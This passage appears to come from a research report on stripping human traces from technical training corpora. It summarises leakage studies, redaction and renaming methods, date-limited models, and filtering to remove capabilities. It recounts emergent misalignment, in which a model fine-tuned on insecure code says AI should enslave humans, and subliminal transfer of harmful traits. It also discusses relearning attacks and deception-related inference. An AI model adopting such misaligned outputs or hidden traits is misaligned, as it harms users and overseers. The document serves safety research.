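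Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat users differently, which bears more directly on manipulation. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B purely technical programming problems along with a description of the developer asking for help. They varied the developer's nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs. Up to 65% of responses referred to these details, for example with a greeting from the user's culture. The descriptions reduced Gemini's accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points but improved GPT-OSS's.

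Both models had general pretraining, so they could have learned from ordinary text which greeting suits which nationality. A model trained on a technical corpus would learn much less about this, although it would learn some of it from locale tables.

### Models trained on scientific papers

Galactica is the best-known large model trained mainly on papers. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained it from scratch on 106 billion tokens, with 83% from papers, 7% from code and 6.5% from reference works. They argued that a curated corpus lets developers understand what goes into a model, which builders of a technical corpus also want. But the papers covered medicine as well as physics, and 1% of the corpus was filtered web pages, about a billion tokens or the equivalent of several thousand books.

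Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica for social bias as well as scientific ability. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other, Galactica gave the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability 60.5% of the time. A model with no preference would score 50%, and OPT scored 69.5%. Like StarCoderBase, Galactica therefore seems to have learned some stereotypes, but fewer than a general model. Its developers can't say how much of the stereotyping came from the papers and how much from the web pages and encyclopedias.

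Galactica also learned how scientists cite each other. Given a passage, it could suggest which paper a scientist would cite there, and larger versions reproduced the overall distribution of citations more accurately. Citation depends partly on what is true and partly on who is well known, so predicting it well means modeling a human institution. Taylor and colleagues treated citation prediction as a useful feature.

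Some smaller models were trained only on scholarly text. *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024) describes several science models. BioBERT started from BERT, so its training included general text. SciBERT and ScholarBERT were trained from scratch on papers and other scholarly text from many fields. The paper also introduces AnnualBERT, a series of models trained only on arXiv, an online archive that is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science. The 2008 version was trained on 1.2 billion words and the 2020 version on 2.7 billion. The researchers evaluated AnnualBERT on standard scientific language tasks, which don't measure what it learned about people.

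In *ArXiv-to-Model*, Gupta (2026) trained a 1.36-billion-parameter model on the source files of mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics papers. The analysis covers practical matters such as training stability and how much usable text remains after cleaning.

Testing models like these for stereotypes would be an easy way to see what they learn about people from technical papers. The 2008 AnnualBERT would be the safest choice because computer scientists have since written many papers about stereotypes in language models, often with examples. A model trained on recent papers could therefore have seen descriptions of the tests during training. The 2008 model's results would still reflect scientists' prose, so they would reveal little about what models learn from measurements or proofs.

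### Models without text

The clearest examples of models without general pretraining are those that never read any text. ESM-2 learned only from protein sequences, written as strings of letters that stand for amino acids. Its developers tested what it had learned about how proteins fold and found that it had learned a lot. Developers of physics models, such as the Polymathic AI group mentioned earlier, mostly check how accurately a model can continue a simulation or reconstruct missing measurements. These tests don't measure whether a model knows anything about people.

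Protein language models show at least one sign of human influence. In *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life* (2024), Ding and Steinhardt found that these models give higher probabilities to proteins from some species than from others, regardless of the protein. Much of the difference came from how often each species appears in the databases. Scientists decide which species to sequence, so the bias partly reflects what interests biologists. It is evidence that people exist and perhaps reveals a little about their institutions, but it would be of no obvious use to a manipulator.

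A researcher could look for stronger traces with probes. For example, a model trained on air pollution records might represent the day of the week, because nitrogen dioxide levels follow a weekly cycle. The researcher could train a probe to predict the weekday from the model's embeddings, and repeat the test on an untrained model's embeddings and on the raw measurements. If the weekday were much easier to predict from the trained model's embeddings than from the other two, training would have made a fact about human society more usable, even though the developers wanted only a forecast.

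### An unnamed city and insecure code

Two important experiments often come up in discussions of what models can learn from data that seems harmless, but neither shows leakage from a technical corpus.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements that each gave the distance between a known city and one identified only by a number. One distance places the unnamed city on a circle around the known one, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third usually settles which is right. After training, the models could often say that the unnamed city was Paris, and could answer questions about it, such as what people eat there. They did this without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

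Deleting every sentence that states a fact may not keep a model from learning it. In the experiment, none of the training statements contained the name, but the models worked it out by combining hints from many of them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so this risk may grow as models improve.

However, the models had already learned the map of the world and what the French eat. A model trained only on a technical corpus could at most find a point on the globe and connect it with other data from the same place, such as an air-quality record with a dip on Sundays. In another of the paper's tasks, which is closer to technical data, models trained on separate pairs of inputs and outputs of an unknown function could often write the function's definition. This suggests that a model can combine scattered evidence about things other than people, but the models in this task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also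 had general pretraining.

In the second experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. They had removed comments from the code and excluded examples with revealing variable names. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20% of the time, and some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

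The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The cause was apparently the implied intention to harm someone who had asked for help. GPT-4o could connect that intention with other kinds of malice because it had been trained on a great deal of text about malicious people.

A variation shows the role of general pretraining more clearly. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers that included ones with sinister associations, such as 666. This model also gave some harmful answers, mainly when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Nothing about the quantity 666 is sinister, so a model trained from scratch on mathematics would have no basis for treating it differently from 667.

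These results show that a model with general pretraining can infer hidden facts and connect code with human intentions. They matter to anyone fine-tuning an existing model on technical data, because the model already has knowledge of people that the data can activate. They don't show whether a model could form a concept of malice from code alone.

### The missing experiment

A researcher could measure leakage from code directly by cleaning one code corpus to several levels and training the same model from scratch on each version. The levels could follow the four versions of the clinic function, from unchanged code to bare control flow. Every model would need the same number of training tokens, because cleaning shortens files and a model trained on less text may score lower for that reason alone. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment that tests what the models learned about people.

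The closest study is *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* by Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024). They trained small models (124 million parameters each) from scratch on about 200 million tokens of Python. One version of the data was unchanged, one had no comments, and one had no comments and a random eight-character string in place of each identifier. They then gave all the models the same logic tests.

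| Training data | Proof questions with three possible answers | Simple questions about short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Python | 34% | 5% |
| Comments removed | 23% | 4% |
| Comments removed and identifiers randomized | 0% | 1% |

This table doesn't show that renaming removes nearly everything a model learns from code. Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, and the model trained on unchanged code did no better than that. The others did worse largely because they failed to answer in the required form. Models trained on ordinary web text also scored 0% on the proof questions, though they had certainly learned at least as much English as the models trained on code. When Uchiyama and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on 10,000 worked examples, a model trained on web text got 50% right and one trained on Python got 34%, which reversed their order.

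The most heavily cleaned version also wasn't fully clean. In the example Uchiyama and colleagues print, the randomized program still returns "remove" and "continue", because they replaced identifiers but not text strings. Those strings could reveal much of what renaming was meant to hide, as with the clinic function.

Other researchers have cleaned code in similar ways but started from models with general pretraining. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on code with comments removed, variables renamed, keywords replaced with nonsense, or other changes. Changing the code's structure generally hurt the models' performance more than changing its names and comments. *Eliciting Better Multilingual Structured Reasoning from LLMs through Code* (2024) reports that comments affected how well a fine-tuned model reasoned. Both studies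 are useful for deciding what to keep in a corpus, but their models had already learned about people before being trained on the cleaned code.

A better experiment would need tests that don't rely on English, since a model trained on heavily cleaned code would fail an English test whatever it had learned about people. The researcher could write the test in code, for example by giving a model two booking programs that differ only in whether they send patients a reminder at 15:00 or 03:00, and recording which program the model assigns a higher probability. A similar pair about backing up a server, which is usually done at night, would show whether the model simply assigns higher probabilities to larger numbers. For models trained on versions of the corpus without readable numbers, the researcher would have to use probes and compare the results with those from an untrained model.

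The tests would also have to be large. Suppose two models answer n independent yes-or-no questions each and both are right about half the time. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.5/n). For a difference of two percentage points to be three standard errors from zero, n must be

n = 0.5 × (3/0.02)² = 11,250

StereoSet's 2,100 sentences could reliably show only differences of about five points, so it might miss a small but real effect of cleaning.

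Each of Uchiyama and colleagues' small models took less than a day to train on one graphics card, so three runs at each of four levels of cleaning would take less than two weeks. Interpreting a negative result would be harder, because a model with 124 million parameters may miss traces that a model a thousand times larger would find. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the benefit of cleaning shrinks as models grow.

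## How to remove human traces from code, text and measurements

Scrubbing means removing or rewriting traces in a corpus before training, and the traces that remain afterwards are its residue. The order of the steps matters because some destroy clues that others rely on. A program that looks for passwords works better while the variable beside the password still has a name like `pwd`, so redaction has to come before renaming variables.

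### Choosing what to keep out

A builder should first decide which of the five grades of knowledge the system must not have, because that determines how much to remove.

| Grade to keep out | What has to go, at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Names, contact details, version histories and personal records |
| Psychology | Comments, messages to users, most prose and behavioural research |
| Institutions | Calendars, payroll and booking logic, licences and weekly cycles in measurements |
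| Bodies and senses | Medicine, product standards, sense-based units and compressed pictures |
| Existence | Everything, because someone chose the files |

Someone worried mainly about manipulation might leave in information about human bodies and concentrate on the first two rows. Filtering out only information about individuals removes very little useful data.

The next step is to choose sources and drop whole documents, which is more reliable than cleaning them line by line. The builder can use file type to remove the documentation, bug reports, web pages and notebooks that made up over a fifth of StarCoder's data. For the rest, the builder can train a classifier to find documents about people, remove those, and read a random sample of what remains.

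Finding no information about people in a small sample doesn't rule it out in the rest of the corpus. If 300 randomly chosen documents contain none, the builder can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the remaining documents contain any. In a corpus of ten million documents, nearly 100,000 could still contain information about people.

### Redacting personal details

Li and colleagues redacted personal details from the code used to train StarCoder. First, 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries marked 22,950 personal details in extracts of about 50 lines each. The researchers then trained a small model to find such details and ran it over 815 gigabytes of data. Finally, they replaced each name, email address, password and access key with a placeholder for its type, and each IP address with one of five made-up private addresses.

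The detector's accuracy varied a lot by type of detail:

| Type of detail | Share of real details it found | Share of its detections that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| Names | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| Passwords | 96.0% | 70.9% |
| Internet addresses | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| Access keys | 80.8% | 62.4% |
| Usernames | 74.8% | 52.2% |

Li and colleagues left usernames in the code because they were detected so poorly. To reduce false alarms, they also ignored any name without a space, so a first name on its own stays in.

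These figures compare the detector with the crowd workers, who missed some details themselves. In 300 files that the researchers checked by hand, the workers had found 89% of the names. If they also found 89% of the names in the test files, the detector really found between 87% and 98% of them, depending on how many it caught that the workers had missed.

Developers still use this data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on a subset of it. A newer pipeline, in *CIDR* (2026), prepares industrial source code in ten steps. It cleans the current files with five kinds of detector, then rewrites the version history, which would otherwise preserve the authors' names and every deleted line. If a final check finds a remaining secret or a serious personal detail, the pipeline withholds the whole project until someone investigates. This is a good rule, though the check can catch only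 what its detectors recognize. The pipeline also scans only comments and text strings in code files, so it would miss the name in a function called `fix_for_osei`.

Simple rules work for details with a fixed format, such as credit card numbers, but according to *PIIBench* (2026) they fail on names in free text, job titles in prose and usernames in logs. Detectors can also remove too much, so *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) measures both how many personal details a tool finds and how many ordinary business terms it leaves in place. Someone cleaning a physics corpus should also check that technical terms survive, because a name detector might remove "Newton" from "Newton's laws".

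The choice of replacement also affects what a model can learn about people. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes placeholders, hashes (codes computed from the original text) and masks, but its own method substitutes realistic fake details. Realistic fakes keep sentences readable, but a model can still learn from them what names look like. A hash gives the same person the same code everywhere, so a reasoner can link everything that person wrote. A plain placeholder is usually best here, although using a separate one for each type of detail shows that people have names, passwords and addresses. To test the removal process, the builder can plant a few thousand invented details in a copy of the corpus, run the process on it and count how many remain.

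### Stripping comments and renaming identifiers

Next, the builder should record any units mentioned in the comments and then remove the comments. A note such as "in rpm" may be the only statement of what a number means. A parser, which breaks a program into its grammatical parts, is safer than a text search for finding comments, because the two slashes that start a comment in many languages also appear in web addresses. Python programmers often put explanations in a text string at the top of a function, which a simple comment remover would leave in place.

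The builder then replaces each identifier with a meaningless label, using the same label for every occurrence within a file. If the program no longer passes its tests, the tool has probably renamed something that another file or a text string refers to. Names from shared libraries have to stay unless the builder also renames them in the libraries.

Models can partly recover names that have been removed from code. For *DOBF*, Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues (2021) replaced the names in Python and Java files with labels such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_0`, then trained a model to restore them. When every name defined in a file was hidden, the model recovered 45.6% exactly, or 49.7% if it had earlier been trained on ordinary code. JSNice, an older tool, suggests names for JavaScript programs whose developers have shortened the originals.

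Lacomis, Yin and colleagues (2019) tried the same in *DIRE* with compiled C programs that a decompiler had turned back into readable code with placeholder variable names. Their model restored 74.3% of the original names exactly. General language models, trained on far more programs than either of these systems, can also suggest plausible names for such code.

These scores combine what can be inferred from the scrubbed program with what the model learned from other programs, and a builder needs to separate the two. In one of DOBF's examples, the program always removes the first item from a list, and the model correctly names the list "queue". If the program removed the last item instead, the model would name it "stack". Any reasoner could find the order of removal in the scrubbed program, but the model learned the word "queue" only from other programs that still had their names.

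The DIRE results suggest how much outside knowledge contributes. DIRE's accuracy was 85.5% for functions whose code also appeared in the training data, but 35.3% for the rest. Even the lower figure depends on DIRE having learned from other programs how people name things. A system trained only on fully scrubbed code would have no such examples, so it could learn what a variable does but not what people call it.

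A few uncleaned files can let a model learn to restore names removed from the rest of the code. When Lacomis and colleagues trained their model on only 1% of their programs, it still restored 40% of the names in functions it had seen and 5.3% in functions it hadn't. A system wouldn't learn to restore names in exactly this way, but it would find similar examples in a corpus where names remain in 1% of the files.

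### Making style uniform

Automatic formatters remove an author's layout habits from code, but deeper habits of style take more work. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a model can learn to undo many random changes, so making such changes is a poor way to hide these habits.

The builder of a corpus should convert equivalent pieces of code to the same form. If all loops become `while` loops, nobody can tell which ones started as `for` loops. Compiling does some of this automatically, and Lacomis and colleagues show two different C loops that produce identical instructions. But classifiers can still identify many authors from compiled code, so the builder should train one on the finished corpus. If it identifies authors better than chance, some personal style remains.

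### Replacing tables and restating quantities

For each list of currencies, time zones or public holidays in a program, the builder can either delete it along with the code that depends on it or fill it with invented entries. Shuffling the names in a real list isn't enough, because a reasoner could still identify the rows by their numbers. The invented values should come from a simple random process, and the program should still run with them.

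A builder can remove the metre and the second from measurements by restating lengths as multiples of the wavelength of the 21.1-centimetre radio wave that hydrogen emits, and times as multiples of that wave's period. The ratios between values stay the same, so they still show people's habit of choosing round numbers.

Rounding helps with measurements, which often have more digits than the instrument's precision justified, but not with settings that somebody chose exactly. A search for common divisors across the corpus will show whether the old units are still detectable, and an equation whose sides no longer have the same dimensions points to a conversion error. Converting units based on human senses, such as the lumens discussed earlier, also requires the original physical measurements.

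### Filtering measurements

To remove a weekly cycle, the builder can estimate the average effect of each weekday and subtract it. This works badly if the effect changes over time, as it did for nitrogen dioxide in American cities, where the Sunday dip shrank from 28 percentage points to 12. Correcting for a constant 20-point dip would leave an 8-point dip at the start and create an 8-point rise at the end. Estimating the cycle separately for each short period avoids most of this error but doesn't remove the effects of holidays, which the builder has to find one by one.

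Daily cycles are harder to remove because traffic and sunlight both follow a 24-hour pattern. Subtracting the whole cycle would also remove the sun's effects on the air. The builder may have to use instruments far from towns instead.

An evenly spaced grid of satellite readings reveals less about where people live than a list of stations, which tend to be near people. Deleting a station's coordinates helps only a little, since a long record of daylight or temperature indicates its latitude. Shifting all the dates by the same number of days hides which day is Sunday but leaves the seven-day cycle intact.

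The test for a weekly cycle should also measure periods of six and eight days. If the signal is stronger at seven days than at those periods, the filter removed too little. If it is much weaker, the filter removed too much. Natural weather varies a little at every period, so a reasoner could notice the missing variation. The builder can replace it with random noise of the same strength as at neighboring periods.

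### Having a model rewrite the corpus

Instead of taking all these steps, a builder could ask a general language model to rewrite every document in neutral form, keeping only the technical content. But the model's choice of words and examples can introduce its own knowledge of people into the corpus. It may also pass on traits that no reader can find in the text.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning (recounted in Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026, *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*). They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student then picked owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had filtered out any mention of the trait. Teachers with harmful tendencies also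 passed those on through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues ran a test closer to rewriting a corpus. A teacher model paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models were then fine-tuned on 10,000 of the paraphrases. Students of a teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and under 4 for three other animals. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal.

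Cloud and colleagues claimed that the effect requires teacher and student to share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation by treating the trait as a direction in the teacher's internal activity. It finds that this direction helps predict a model's own output more reliably than another model's. Other experiments have passed traits between different models, but Feng, Springer and colleagues report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that this transfer is weak for number sequences. In a related experiment that used ordinary answers instead of numbers, readers could often find subtle hints of the trait in the text, so the transfer may not have been hidden.

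Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains only a small add-on. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing.

Feng and colleagues reproduced the first result with 25,800 examples. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on. But with 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Full training may therefore not protect a model, especially since a corpus normally has far more than 500,000 documents.

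A new system trained from scratch on the rewritten corpus doesn't share a starting model with the rewriter, so subliminal learning is probably a smaller risk than the rewriter's visible choices. It is a much more serious concern for someone who fine-tunes the rewriter itself or a closely related model. All the language models in these experiments had general pretraining, so the results don't show that a student could gain a model of humans this way. Where a fixed rule can do the rewriting, it is safer because it adds nothing from outside the corpus.

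### One report from start to finish

Suppose a corpus includes this invented report on a water pump in a block of flats:

"Booster pump, 14 Ferry Road. Mina Okafor, Friday 6 March. Residents say the new pump wakes them, so it now runs more slowly at night."

| Time | Flow (litres a minute) | Noise in nearest bedroom (dBA) |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 4 | 29 |
| 07:30 | 96 | 47 |
| 13:00 | 38 | 39 |
| 19:00 | 81 | 45 |

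```python
# Speeds in rpm. Mrs Lund in flat 12 is a light sleeper.
def pump_speed(hour, flow):
    limit = 1200 if hour >= 22 or hour < 7 else 2400
    return min(600 + 15 * flow, limit)
```

The builder wants to exclude individuals and psychology but keeps the report as an example of pump control. The strictest choice would be to drop it, since it is about people's homes.

Redaction should catch the name "Mina Okafor", but a detector limited to StarCoder's six types of detail would miss "14 Ferry Road" and "flat 12", because street addresses aren't among them. The builder records that the speeds are in revolutions per minute, then deletes the comment and the introductory text, which also removes the addresses. The builder also has to delete the noise column, because its unit is weighted for human hearing and the weighting can't be undone without the sound spectrum, which nobody kept.

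Next, the builder renames the identifiers and converts flow to cubic metres per second and speed to revolutions per second. To hide the time of day, the builder adds five hours to every clock time and counts seconds from the new midnight. The result is:

| v1 | v2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00135 |
| 28800 | 0.000067 |
| 45000 | 0.0016 |
| 64800 | 0.00063 |

```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    v3 = 20 if 10800 <= v1 < 43200 else 40
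    return min(10 + 15000 * v2, v3)
```

The script still controls the pump correctly, provided its inputs use the new units and clock. Its residue includes:

| Residue | What a reasoner could infer |
|---|---|
| The highest flow is about 24 times the lowest | The users need much more water at some times of day than at others |
| A lower speed limit for 32,400 seconds, or three eighths of a day | Someone has a reason to avoid fast running at those times |
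| The lowest flow falls within that period | The reason may concern the users' own routine |
| Every time is a multiple of 1,800 seconds | The makers divide the day into 24 or 48 parts |
| Speeds of 10, 20 and 40, and a factor of 15,000 | They favor round numbers in base ten |
| Four readings at uneven intervals | Somebody probably took them by hand |

An engineer would guess that people are asleep while the limit applies, but that guess relies on outside knowledge of homes and pumps. A system with only this file couldn't tell whether the limit protects sleepers, saves electricity or reduces wear. With thousands of similar files about lifts, fans and doorbells, it could start to rule out the other explanations.

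The report now reveals nothing about Mina Okafor or Mrs Lund and very little about anyone's feelings, so it roughly meets the builder's aim. It still describes the daily routine, so it would fail a stricter standard that also excluded facts about bodies. Removing the routine would mean deleting the two time limits and most of the table, and the report would no longer explain how to run the pump.

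### Gaps as evidence

Removing traces consistently leaves evidence about whoever removed them. Suppose nine out of ten ordinary programs contain at least one comment, and a reasoner knows this from a programming manual in the corpus. A program without comments is then ten times as likely if somebody stripped the comments from the corpus as if nobody did, which is about 3.3 bits of evidence. Ten unrelated programs without comments provide 33 bits, enough to overcome odds of billions to one against stripping.

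The reasoner could then ask why a corpus would describe stars, metals and machines in detail but skip every document about its makers. A likely explanation is that the makers didn't want readers to know about them. That fact about the makers' psychology is more relevant to deception than most of what the builder removed.

Deleting a whole sentence leaves a less obvious gap than replacing a name with a placeholder, and dropping an entire file type is less obvious than cutting a paragraph from every file. The dataset's builder can also remove descriptions of the missing material. If comments have been stripped from Python code, for example, the builder can remove the chapter on comments from the Python manual. But other chapters may refer to that one, and any program that reads Python code has to include a rule for skipping comments.

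## How well removal has held up in experiments

Nobody appears to have trained a model on a corpus without traces of people. The closest experiments tried to remove something narrower, either all text from after a certain year or all text on one subject, so their models still learned plenty about people from the remaining text. But the experiments show how much of the targeted text gets past a filter, how hard it is to notice, and how easily a model regains the missing knowledge.

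### A model that should know nothing after 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a language model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. One purpose was to study how well a model can predict events that its training text doesn't cover, so including later text would spoil the results.

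Later text can get in when a modern document has the wrong date in its catalogue entry, or when an editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. To find such cases, Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect anachronisms in n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. For example, a book supposedly from 1925 that mentions the "United Nations Security Council" can't all be from 1925. The classifier classified whole documents, not separate passages.

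The filter missed some later text. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The larger version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie names Roosevelt and lists three laws, but dates two of them to 1935 instead of 1933.

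Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicts a second world war is unlikely. Someone who asked the model only that question would have concluded that the filter had worked.

Averages can also hide leaked facts. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more surprising, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, as expected for a model that wasn't trained on text about them. A model can pass this test and still correctly name the president in 1936, because a few leaked facts barely change an average over thousands of events.

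Modern AI tools were another source of contamination. Newer software for transcribing scanned pages is more accurate, but it tended to insert modern facts that weren't on the page. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to help train talkie to hold conversations, and after this training the smaller version responded in listicles. Using a general model to rewrite a technical corpus carries a similar risk.

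It is hard to say how much the date limit weakened Talkie. It did worse on knowledge tests than a model of the same design trained on modern web pages, but leaving out questions about things that didn't exist in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Bad scans and a different mix of subjects may explain much of the rest.

### Leaks in other date-limited models

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used fixed rules to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details from 54 billion tokens of older text. They still consider leakage difficult to eliminate completely. They mention that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", a phrase that comes from the scanning.

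The same group restricted the answers a modern model could write for their model to imitate. They accepted an answer only if all its words came from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A builder who uses a model to rewrite documents could adopt the same rule to prevent it from adding new vocabulary, though the model would still choose which words to keep and in what order.

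*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) reports the most thorough check of a date limit, on a model meant to be trained only on Chinese books written before 1840. Many of the books had no date, so Liu first assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. A model trained on books dated this way was given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, and it correctly predicted the next, which was not yet in use then.

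Liu then used a language model to classify the books again, and deleted paragraphs that contained later reign names, publishers or modern scholars. A search for those same markers found almost nothing, which showed only that the deletion rules had run. A search for different markers found at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

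None of the tests on the new model revealed this material. Liu divided the model's surprise at accounts of historical events by a modern model's surprise at the same accounts. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, while comparisons between modern models showed almost no difference. The result reflects a mostly successful cutoff, but it can't show that the corpus is clean. Anyone checking a technical corpus should therefore test the model and also search the corpus for traces that the cleaning rules didn't target.

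Financial researchers also train date-limited models, such as the DatedGPT and ChronoGPT families, so that they can test trading strategies on past data without using a model trained on information about later prices. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports that its models are worse at predicting text from after their cutoff, while He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found that such models can still do well on standard language tests. Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained on a trillion tokens of web text and claim that their approach eliminates leakage "by construction". This is more plausible for web pages than for old books, because a copy of a page saved in 2015 can't contain text from 2016. Timestamps can't be used in the same way to tell whether a line of code reveals something about people.

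### Removing a dangerous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed about 8% of documents in the main training phase. A milder version ran the flagged documents in the final phase through a classifier and kept those classified as safe.

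The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but less hazardous biology. Such tests can be misleading, since always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance.

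The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology. However, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering this thoroughly can therefore remove more harmless text than harmful text.

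Further training did not easily restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subject, and these models resisted relearning it more than ten times better than models that had only been modified after their initial training. The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't a lot for a determined attacker.

Supplying the missing information in a prompt was much easier. The filtered models answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, because they could still read a biology text and use it.

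### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. A document about farming may contain one sentence about a disease, and dropping the whole document to remove that sentence would also lose the farming content. They removed medical content, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep the rest of biology.

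A small classifier first labeled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. One version of the method kept the medical tokens in the model's input but didn't train the model to predict them. The other version also replaced those tokens in the input with a blank marker.

The second version worked better. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Their knowledge of biology fell slightly, and their knowledge of other subjects was unaffected.

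Rathi and Radford also tested how quickly further training on medical text restored the knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

Two other findings are less encouraging for anyone who wants to remove people from a corpus. Small increases in the classifier's error rate made the filtering much less effective. A simple probe of the filtered models' internal activity could also distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as a probe of an unfiltered model. A model can therefore lack knowledge of a subject but still represent it as distinct. A model trained on a corpus without people might similarly represent their absence.

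### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filters make mistakes, so Shilov and colleagues tried a method that tolerates some of them. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, and the gradient specifies the direction and size of each adjustment. In selective gradient masking, the developer sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on text labeled as about that subject adjusts only this part, and the developer sets its parameters to zero after training.

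The method also works for some of the text that the labels miss. Once the reserved part starts to specialize in the subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly changes that part too.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once a little Spanish got past the filter, but with masking it improved much more slowly. In one run with masking, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled, but the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. The leakage, as Shilov and colleagues define it, was therefore about 0.7%. With filtering, it is always 100%, because the model learns normally from anything the filter misses.

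They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it took to restore the knowledge:

| Method | Biology text needed to catch up with an unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| Erasing the knowledge after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Dropping biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also dropping medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
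| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The original corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so after filtering or masking, the models needed well over half that much text to catch up. Masking slowed training on other subjects by 5 to 6%. But these models were tiny by current standards, with at most 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with it.

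### Genomes without certain viruses

The Arc Institute and its partners trained the model Evo 2 on DNA rather than human language. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. In tests, the model did badly at predicting such genomes and the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The omission also makes Evo 2 less useful for legitimate research on those viruses.

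In 2025, Black and colleagues restored some of the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on genomes of viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting related viruses that weren't in the new data. A user can also put a sequence directly into the model's input, like text in a chatbot's prompt.

The developers had an advantage that a corpus builder lacks, because genetic databases record which organism each sequence came from. But deleting every file labeled as a virus doesn't remove all viral sequences, because about 8% of the human genome consists of the remains of ancient viruses that inserted themselves into our ancestors' DNA.

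### What a 99% filter leaves behind

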